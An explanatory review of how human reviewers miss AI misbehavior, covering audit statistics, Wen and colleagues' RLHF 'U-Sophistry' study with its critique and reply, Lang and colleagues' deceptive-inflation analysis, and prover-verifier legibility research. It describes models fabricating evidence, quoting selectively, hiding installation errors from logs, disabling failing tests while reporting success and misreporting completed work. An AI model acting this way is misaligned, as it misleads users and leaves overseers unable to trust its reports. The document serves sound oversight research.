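# How human reviewers miss AI misbehavior when outputs are persuasive or hard to verify

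## What it means for a reviewer to miss misbehavior

AI companies and outside auditors want to know how often an AI system deceives its users, breaks its rules or claims to have done work it has not done. They usually have human reviewers label a sample of the system's outputs as acceptable or not, then count the unacceptable ones. A reviewer misses misbehavior by labeling a wrong or deceptive output acceptable. This can happen because the output is persuasive, or because checking it would take more time, skill or evidence than the reviewer has. Each miss lowers the count, so an audit with many misses can make a system look better behaved than it is.

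### How an audit arrives at a rate

Most audits follow roughly the same steps. Someone draws a random sample of outputs from real use, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) flags the ones most likely to be bad. People then read and label the flagged outputs, and the auditor reports the confirmed cases as a share of the sample.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. They drew 10,000 sessions at random from September 2025. A language-model judge read each session four times and flagged 576 in which the user might be expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 300 of these. Clinicians read the other 276 and confirmed the risk in 45. The chatbot had pointed the user to a crisis line in all but three of those 45. The researchers found no further failures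 in a second batch of 10,000 sessions from December. The published failure rate of 0.38% is these three cases as a share of the 800 sessions the judge flagged across both batches. As a share of all 20,000 sessions, it would be 0.015%.

That figure leaves out anything the judge failed to flag, because no clinician in the main audit read those sessions. So the team also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found six with signs of risk, and the judge had flagged all six. With only six cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's detection rate runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge might still miss nearly half of risky sessions.

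Some audits use software to do all the labeling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had a GPT-5 model grade about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior and reported rates per 100,000 replies. They describe their measurement procedures as validated but possibly imperfect. Such audits still rely on human judgment when someone checks the grader against labels that people wrote.

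### Sensitivity, specificity and a trap in the names

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well reviewers do. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that they catch, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that they pass. Flagging an acceptable output is a false alarm. The terms come from medical testing, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines them the same way for diseased and healthy samples.

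In medicine, a miss is called a "false negative" because the test came back negative when the condition was present. Several key papers on AI instead treat "correct" as the positive label, so a reviewer who approves a wrong answer has produced a false *positive*. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls the rate of these errors the "human false positive rate". *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention for AI judges. There, "sensitivity" means the share of *right* answers that the judge accepts, so a judge can have excellent sensitivity and still accept most of the wrong answers. Stamatis and colleagues use "false negative" for the chatbot's own failures, the three sessions in which it gave no crisis line, rather than for a reviewer's failure to spot them. From here on, "miss"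 means a bad output that a reviewer passes, whatever the original paper calls it.

### Who checks the reviewers

We can only say that a reviewer missed something if we know the right answer. In practice, the right answer is a reference label (often called a "gold label"), which we treat as the truth when scoring a reviewer or classifier. For a multiple-choice question, the reference is the answer key, but for real conversations it is usually another person's opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI conversations may disempower users, scored its classifiers against human labels on 50 conversations.

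Human reference labels are wrong often enough to be a concern. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests whether users can trick AI systems into answering harmful requests, compared an automated evaluator's verdicts with human labels and found 84 disagreements. New reviewers then relabeled those 84 responses without knowing either earlier verdict. In 74 cases, the first human labeler had marked the response harmful and the evaluator had not, and the new reviewers judged 16 of these harmless. In the other ten, only the evaluator had marked the response harmful, and the new reviewers agreed with it on two, which the first labeler had therefore missed. The recheck covered only disagreements, so any harmful response that both the labeler and the evaluator had passed would still be labeled harmless.

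A label that doesn't match what the reviewer is checking for can do more damage than a carelessly assigned one. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the reference label recorded whether an answer had repeated one planted falsehood, while the AI judge was looking for any factual error. Humans reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by the judge and found that none were actually false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had correctly caught a different error.

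A classifier's correct answer can also be scored as an error when the reference is a person who overlooks errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with the company's automated fact-checker on 75% of claims. When OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the fact-checker tended to identify more errors correctly than the people had. If OpenAI had assumed the human labels were correct, it would have concluded that its fact-checker was too strict.

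### What a miss does to the measured rate

Let *p* be the true rate of misbehavior, *s* the sensitivity of the review and *c* its specificity. The audit's count has two sources. Bad outputs make up a share *p* of the sample, and reviewers catch a fraction *s* of them. Acceptable outputs make up the remaining 1 − *p*, and reviewers wrongly flag a fraction 1 − *c* of those. The measured rate *m* is the sum:

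*m* = *s·p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

Epidemiologists have long used this relation for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the law of total probability.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain misbehavior, so *p* is 1%. Reviewers catch 60 of the 100 and raise no false alarms, so *s* is 0.6 and *c* is 1. The second term is then zero, and *m* is 0.6 × 0.01, so the audit reports a rate of 0.6% instead of 1%.

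These reviewers look reliable from the outside because they labeled 9,960 of the 10,000 conversations correctly, an accuracy of 99.6%. But a reviewer who passed every conversation without reading it would score 99%. Choi and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, noting that a judge that accepts nearly everything will appear accurate when most answers are right.

The sensitivity in the formula is that of the whole pipeline, not just the reviewers. If the classifier flags 75 of the 100 bad conversations and reviewers confirm 60 of those, the reviewers' sensitivity is 80%, but the pipeline's is 60%, so the audit still reports 0.6%.

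False alarms raise the measured rate, and when the behavior is rare they can raise it a lot, because there are so many acceptable outputs to flag by mistake. If the reviewers in the example also flagged 40 of the 9,900 acceptable conversations, an error rate of only 0.4%, the audit would report exactly 1%, the correct rate, even though 40 of the flagged conversations were acceptable. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, encountered this problem at Pinterest, where they estimate each day what share of views goes to rule-breaking posts. When one view in a thousand is bad, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is enough to make about half of everything flagged a mistake. Misses therefore lower the measured rate only when they outnumber false alarms.

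An auditor who knows *s* and *c* can run the formula backwards:

*p* = (*m* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

In the first example this gives 0.006 / 0.6, or 1%, as it should. Estimating *s* requires a set of cases whose true status someone has established by better means than the review itself, and *s* may change from one model to the next. The correction also fails when the review finds nothing, because zero divided by any positive *s* is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that handle customer transactions. On one batch of conversations, the check reported no defects, but human review confirmed 23.

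### Hard to verify, persuasive, or both

An output can be hard to verify without being persuasive. For example, a model asked for the total interest on a mortgage whose rate changes eleven times in thirty years might reply with a single wrong figure and no argument or reassurance. To find the error, a reviewer would have to rebuild the payment schedule, which might take an hour.

An output can be persuasive even when it is easy to verify. For example, a reviewer might have a six-line notice that lists a library's Friday closing time as five, while the model's answer gives it as eight. The answer explains in two smooth paragraphs that the earlier time applies only to the reading room, and quotes a sentence that does not appear in the notice. The reviewer could check this against the notice on their desk in twenty seconds. If they pass the answer, they do so because the explanation made checking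 seem unnecessary.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a pattern similar to the library case among people scoring language models' answers. Evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers. They skimmed for familiar names and keywords, filled in gaps themselves, and gave mostly positive scores even to answers that contradicted themselves. Evaluators can detect a contradiction within an answer without outside evidence, so difficulty of verification does not explain those scores well.

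The two kinds of miss need different remedies. An extra hour or a spreadsheet would let the reviewer of the mortgage figure catch the problem, but neither would help the reviewer of the library answer, who already had enough time and evidence.

In real work, outputs are often both persuasive and hard to verify. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits software on its own, changes forty files and reports in its summary that it has fixed the bug and all tests pass, but in one file it has switched off the test that was failing. The summary gives the reviewer a reason to stop reading, and the size of the change makes it slow to check the rest. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 55% of those asked about difficulties said that large or multi-file changes were hard to review, and 51% said that it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. More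 than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. These figures are reports of difficulty and do not measure how many faults the developers approved.

Rarity also causes misses, even when no one is trying to persuade the reviewers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), crowds labeled images for an uncommon target. A simple majority rule marked every image as clear when the pooled vote for the target was between about 29% and 43%, but roughly three quarters of those images did show the target.

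### Wrong answers and misbehavior

A wrong answer is a false output. Misbehavior is conduct that the system's developers or users would object to, such as deceiving someone or breaking a rule. The two can occur together or separately. A model that makes an honest arithmetic mistake has given a wrong answer but has not misbehaved. Williams and colleagues track a behavior they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as though it had run a search. This is misbehavior even though the sum may well be right.

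Most studies of human reviewers measure whether they catch wrong answers, because those can be checked against an answer key. How well their results apply to misbehavior depends on the kind of misbehavior. Reviewers can catch some kinds only by noticing that something is false. For example, a claim to have finished a task reads the same whether or not the work exists, and flattery that endorses a user's mistaken belief will look fine to a reviewer who shares the belief. When a model takes an undisclosed shortcut, its account of how it got the result is false, and the reviewer may need a log of its actions to see this. Reviewers can recognize other kinds without looking anything up, such as insults and open refusals to help with reasonable requests.

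The rates that Williams and colleagues measured for one model, GPT-5.4, suggest that the first sort is the more common in ordinary chat.

| Misbehavior | What a reader must find out | Cases per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | That the model presented as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 322 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | That the work is missing or unfinished | 259 |
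| Concealing uncertainty | That the evidence was weaker than stated | 247 |
| Lying about tools | What the tool really returned, if the model used it | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | Nothing beyond the text | 110 |
| Harassment | Nothing beyond the text | 63 |
| Hate | Nothing beyond the text | 39 |

The top four rows are also the four most frequent of all 20 categories in the study. The automated graders could find them more easily because, for these categories, they could read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. A reviewer who sees only the final reply has to find the falsehood without those notes. Even a reviewer who notices that a task is unfinished may take it for an innocent mistake. On the same material, reviewers without the working notes should catch no larger a share of this kind of misbehavior than of plain errors, and perhaps a somewhat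 smaller share.

### Training on human approval

Developers also use reviewers' judgments to train the systems that auditors later examine. Shi, Christ and colleagues write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement", in training as well as in evaluation. Human judgment enters training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs. Because having people rate every output would cost too much, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then repeatedly adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

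This procedure includes no direct check of whether an output is correct. If raters approve outputs with a certain kind of fault, the reward model will tend to score that fault as good work, and training may then produce more of it. Shi and colleagues warn of rewarding behavior that "looks good" without being good. A model trained this way could get better at winning approval without getting better at the task, and Wen and colleagues tested whether that happens under ordinary RLHF.

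## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead reviewers

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for an effect they call "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". It occurs when training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although nobody set out to make it misleading. Earlier researchers had mostly produced such behavior on purpose, by telling a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on bad examples or giving it a reward built to be exploited. Wen and colleagues call this "I-Sophistry". Developers who cause the behavior on purpose know where to look for it, but those who cause it by accident would see approval ratings go up and might reasonably conclude that the model had improved.

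### Correctness, approval and the stand-in for approval

Wen and colleagues separate three things that a training run might reward. The "oracle reward" measures whether the program works or the answer is right. Checking this usually takes experts with no time limit, so developers can't do it for every output. The "human reward" is one person's judgment under a time limit. The "proxy human reward" is what the training run actually maximizes, usually the reward model's score.

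RLHF raises the proxy, and the developer hopes that correctness rises with it. Whether it does depends on the easiest way to score better. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that reviewers approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve, which is the miss rate. Then

approval = *a·t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and reviewers approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. The model could raise that to 70% by getting 75% of the questions right. It could also reach 70% without getting any more questions right, if its wrong answers became convincing enough for reviewers to approve 60% of them. A reward based on approval would be the same in both cases. If a small model can't easily learn to understand the questions better, but can easily learn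 to attach a quotation that sounds relevant, training will mostly teach it to attach quotations.

So far this explains only how approval can diverge from correctness. Learning to fool people takes a further step, because a reward model, rather than a person, scores the model's outputs during training. Many models have exploited an automatic score in ways that would fool nobody. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that scored high on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing summaries that people could barely read.

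Human approval rises too only if the reward model shares a weakness with people, which it may well do because it learned from their ratings. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) suggests why more ratings might not fix this. When raters compare two answers, the data record which one they preferred but not why. If the better answers also tend to share an unwanted trait, the reward model can learn to reward that trait.

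### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

This problem can arise even when raters are careful and skeptical. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed a reviewer who reasons sensibly but sees only part of what the system did. Reviewers are often in this position. For example, someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen the web pages the chatbot read.

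One of their examples is an agent that installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The reviewer sees only the log. If the agent runs the installation normally, a failure prints an error message there, but the agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages.

In an example with made-up values, the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 10, a failure the user can see is worth −5, and a failure the user doesn't know about is worth −8, because the user will carry on as if the software were there. An agent that installs normally is therefore worth 2.5 on average, and an agent that discards errors is worth 1.

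A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discards errors. If the installation fails and the agent discards the errors, the log doesn't mention CUDA, so the reviewer has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. Not trying would be worth 0, and a reviewer who puts the chance of a hidden failure at one in four would value the log at −2. The agent that discards errors then appears to be worth 4 on average, against 2.5 for the agent that doesn't, so training on this reviewer's judgments will favor hiding errors. Training would favor the other agent only if the reviewer believed that a log with no mention of CUDA meant a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time.

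Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The policy (way of behaving) that training produces shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the policy that is actually best, it looks better to the reviewer and makes the reviewer overestimate its results by more on average. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In the example, the reviewer values each hidden failure at −2 when it is worth −8, an overestimate of 6.

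The opposite fault is "overjustification", in which the agent does too much to correct a reviewer's low opinion of its work. For example, an agent may install a package correctly, but the normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A suspicious reviewer will assume the agent didn't do the work, so the agent may learn to print a long, detailed log that the reviewer would rather not read.

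Their main theorem applies when the log is a fixed function of what happened, with no randomness. Take a policy that looks best to the reviewer but isn't best, and compare it with one that is best but doesn't look it. The theorem guarantees that the policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is fairly simple. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

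The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so apparent value minus true value is larger for it. This difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the policy must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. A larger overestimate together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

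The theorem does not show how large the distortion will be, or how often the behavior that looks best will differ from the best behavior in practice. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem would vanish if the reviewer knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, though they call that case unrealistic. Their experiments used simulated reviewers on toy versions of the installation tasks. In the CUDA task, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing normally exactly where the theory predicted.

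They also tried building the reviewer's limited view into the training procedure. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has discarded errors, so no amount of log-based feedback can show how the reviewer would value each behavior.

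Much like the reviewer with the log, a person with three minutes to check an answer about a long story has the story on the screen but not enough time to read it.

### The experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known right answers. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 15 minutes of reading for most people. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

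Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on example answers and arguments, then trained two versions of it with RLHF. One used a "task-specific" reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about these passages. The other used a "general" reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

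There was no comparable collection of human verdicts on programs, so the researchers based the reward on how people checked programs in a pilot study. Those people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

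Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could see the full passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in training, including some who agreed with the model's arguments no matter what they were. The remaining reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

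| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The miss rates come only from questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which questions the model failed. After RLHF, reviewers on the reading task passed about two thirds of the wrong answers, more than the half they would have passed by tossing a coin.

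The first two columns of figures show which kind of error increased. Every error is either a miss (approving a wrong output), which raises approval, or a false alarm (rejecting a right one), which lowers it. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in misses is half the sum of the changes in error and approval, and the rise in false alarms is half the difference (error minus approval). For programming, that comes to about 14 more misses per 100 outputs and no additional false alarms. For the general reward, it is about 8 more misses and one fewer false alarm. For the task-specific reward, it is about 11 more misses and 5 more false alarms. Reviewers in that last setting became worse at recognizing both right and wrong answers, which is why approval rose by only 6 points when the miss rate rose by 24.

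The researchers drew a modest sample of 250 questions per task, including 200 on which both models were right or both were wrong, in balanced numbers. Each miss rate is therefore based on roughly 100 wrong outputs and could easily be off by 10 points, but gaps of 18 to 24 points are too large to be due to chance alone. The error rate rose for 71% of reviewers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people don't account for the gaps. The programming result is the least secure of the three because it depends on ten people and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

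Reviewers rated how confident they were that an output was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. A reviewer who chose "not sure" about a wrong answer therefore counted as having caught it. Some of the rise in misses after RLHF may come from reviewers who would have been unsure before the training but were convinced after it. On the reading task, more reviewers were 100% confident in wrong answers after RLHF. On the programming task, the increase was mostly in reviewers who were 75% confident, perhaps because the student reviewers knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a program.

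Reduced reviewer effort doesn't explain the change. Reviewers used the full three minutes to check reading-comprehension answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the miss rate rose much less.

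### How the wrong outputs got through

Wen and colleagues read through the outputs and the reviewers' comments. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer before training and looked relevant afterwards. One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, and the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open access. The reviewer agreed and gave the statistics as the reason.

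Other wrong answers quoted real text. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly answered that they were an alien race and quoted fragments of the story as support. A reviewer noticed that the original model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but the reviewer of the trained model's answer thought its quotations proved the answer correct. Selective quotation is harder to catch than invented evidence, because a reviewer who looks up the quotation will find it.

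The trained model also contradicted itself less. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which a reviewer can notice without checking the story. RLHF removed many of these contradictions, leaving arguments that were consistent but relied on a subtle causal mistake.

The programs came with no argument, so the problem here was that they were hard to check. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. In one case, the reviewer caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

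The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic ran tests instead, which these programs were good at passing. Reviewers also tended to look first for lines that might read past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of those.

An automated check of the model's internals would not have reliably caught the errors that reviewers missed. Other researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues built a similar probe and tried to improve it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong programs. Testing a detector only on deliberately planted flaws can therefore overstate how well it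 works.

### The critique of the training setup

The most serious challenge came from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted in December 2025 and later published in the ICLR 2026 blog-post track. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they ran its published code for the reading task, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, some choosing A and others B. The original model supplied with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

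Chandna and colleagues traced this to how little of the story the models received. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its usual length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened versions. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without access to any of the story.

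This is damaging because a reward model without access to the story will give a right answer and a wrong one about the same score if their arguments sound equally good. In the approval formula, *t* and *f* are then nearly equal, so raising *a*, the share of right answers, barely raises the model's score. The model could rarely have found the right answer anyway, so it could improve its score only by arguing better.

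Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, which is slightly overstated. An appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the inputs to the model answering the questions, even though that model was given part of it. Most readers would assume the story had been left out of the table to save space.

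Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The code for this task cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might encourage dense programs, which could account for some of the loss of readability. Still, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

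They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. With roughly the original setup, the reward model's score again rose while accuracy slipped. Next, they gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, to handle the longer text. They also had the model reason before choosing its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a drop from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

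This is good evidence that the original setup prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, because the rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human reviewers. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has checked how many of those wrong answers people would accept. RLHF could have made the model more accurate while also making its remaining errors more convincing.

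Missing text can explain why accuracy failed to rise, but it can't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup. Chandna and colleagues ran one more version, in which they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern they call reward hacking, a rising score with *falling* accuracy, did not come back. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have made some difference. Those prompts describe a system that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, which would make invented quotations easier to penalize.

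The critique's summary attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, but this last run doesn't support that. Chandna and colleagues say they lacked the computing budget to separate the causes further. The critique's definition of reward hacking is also narrower than U-Sophistry. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, so a model whose accuracy stays near chance could still be getting better at misleading people.

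### The reply

Wen and colleagues responded on the question of intent in the version of the critique posted in December 2025. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design and described the work as a "model organism" study, in which researchers build a system with a known weakness to study the effects. They had not told the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. In their view, an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, since almost every practical reward can be exploited. They added that intentionality is a spectrum and that people might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

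They said that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs. The largest AI companies may have the computing power to train on long texts, but many others don't. They also argued that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a real limitation, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. The first author had also told the critics that the human judges in an earlier study of AI debate, which supplied the verdicts for the task-specific reward, hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

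The point about realism has some force. Real raters do approve answers without reading the source, and Lang and colleagues show that a partial view is enough to reward the wrong behavior. But a rater with three minutes can still look up one quotation or notice that an answer doesn't fit the opening paragraph, which the reward model couldn't do because it had no text. The reply also doesn't adequately justify shortening the stories given to the model itself, since human raters' limited time is no reason to make the model answer questions about text it hasn't seen.

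The term "model organism" is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which described "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with the artificial setups of earlier work. The researchers may well not have intended the model to mislead anyone, but a reader would have expected the model to have a fair chance of succeeding honestly during training.

### What survives

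The dispute is about how the misleading outputs were produced, and nobody has challenged the findings on how human reviewers judged them. The reviewers had the full text of the story on screen, didn't know which model they were judging, and accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers than the original model's. A flaw in the training code can't change that, so the reading results are sound evidence that people accept wrong answers more often when those answers are optimized to sound right, at least when people have three minutes to judge.

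The results may reflect worse on reviewers than Wen and colleagues set out to show. The reward model had no access to the story, so training could only find arguments that sound good to a judge who hasn't read it. The same arguments then worked on people who had the story and a financial reason to use it. These people lacked the time to read the story, so having access to it gave them little protection.

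The reading results, however, are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In ordinary training, a better answer usually earns a better score, so learning to be right competes with learning to sound right. The experiment's setup removed most of that competition. Neither 65% nor 70% is therefore a sound estimate of the miss rate for a current model trained with RLHF, and the 24-point rise should not be used to correct an audit's figures.

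The programming results hold up somewhat better. The model could see the whole problem about two thirds of the time, and a correct program always earned the reward, so the model could succeed honestly. But the reward depended only on the two easiest tests, so a program that passed those and failed the other thirty earned just as much. The two tests were chosen to resemble human checking, but no human judgments entered the training directly. The result is best read as evidence that a model trained against a shallow check can learn to satisfy people who use the same kind of check.

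Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in production systems, though through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. But they doubt whether this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in standard training.

### Evidence since the dispute

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with human reviewers. The nearest recent work, Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), tests a related idea without human reviewers. It asks whether post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text and includes RLHF, leads models to invent references. Training could reward invented references if raters prefer answers with sources and rarely look them up.

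Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some before and some after post-training. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

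All of this fits the theory, but one prediction Naboulsi registered in advance failed. If reward were driving the fabrication, fabrication should have increased most on questions where inventing a source was most tempting, and it didn't. The models might instead have learned to follow instructions, so that they supply citations when asked, whether or not they have any. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", with the caveat that proof would require changing the reward during training.

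Wen and colleagues changed the reward, so their design is the more informative one despite its faults. Repeating it properly would mean training with full stories and then showing the models' wrong answers to new reviewers. Each of Chandna and colleagues' full-story runs took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the original human study took 150 hours of people's time.

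## Comparisons across training methods and model generations

Wen and colleagues studied models trained to win approval. Outputs can also become harder to judge when developers instead reward correct answers, as they now do for many math and programming tasks where software can check the result. This reward gives a model no reason to show work that a person can follow, or to admit that an attempt failed.

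### Training for correct answers alone

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) studied legibility, or how easily a reader can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The researchers took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on math, and rewarded it for correct final answers to grade-school word problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

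Seventy-five contractors then judged a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from before and after this training. They had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and were told to guess if they ran out of time. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments across all the models they compared and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

The contractors could reliably tell the original model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions, especially for problems the model couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

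That doesn't necessarily mean twice as many misses, because the researchers reported only overall accuracy, which counts misses and false alarms together. A contractor who can't follow a solution may well reject it, which would produce more false alarms and perhaps fewer misses. The scoring may also have added some errors. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A contractor who rejected garbled work with the right final answer would therefore have been marked wrong.

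The experiment is good evidence that training for correctness can make outputs harder to judge, at least for people in a hurry. It doesn't show that they accept more wrong answers as a result, but Wen and colleagues measured that directly.

### Training for checkability

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the large model, the "prover", against a much smaller "verifier", which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training has two stages:

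1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions already labeled right or wrong, so that it learns to score how likely a new solution is to be right.
2. They train the prover to raise that score while playing one of two roles. A "helpful" prover earns the most for solutions that are correct and convincing, and a "sneaky" prover earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

The sneaky solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round. A trick that fooled the previous verifier should no longer work, so the sneaky prover needs a new one.

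The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from an equally capable model trying to fool it. Real models can only approximate these properties.

As the researchers had hoped, solutions that a small model could check were also ones that a hurried person could check. Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems than the original model had. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round.

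The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The contractors labeled a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but a smaller share in later rounds. The researchers call the pilot "potentially flawed" and suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue alone could explain the decline.

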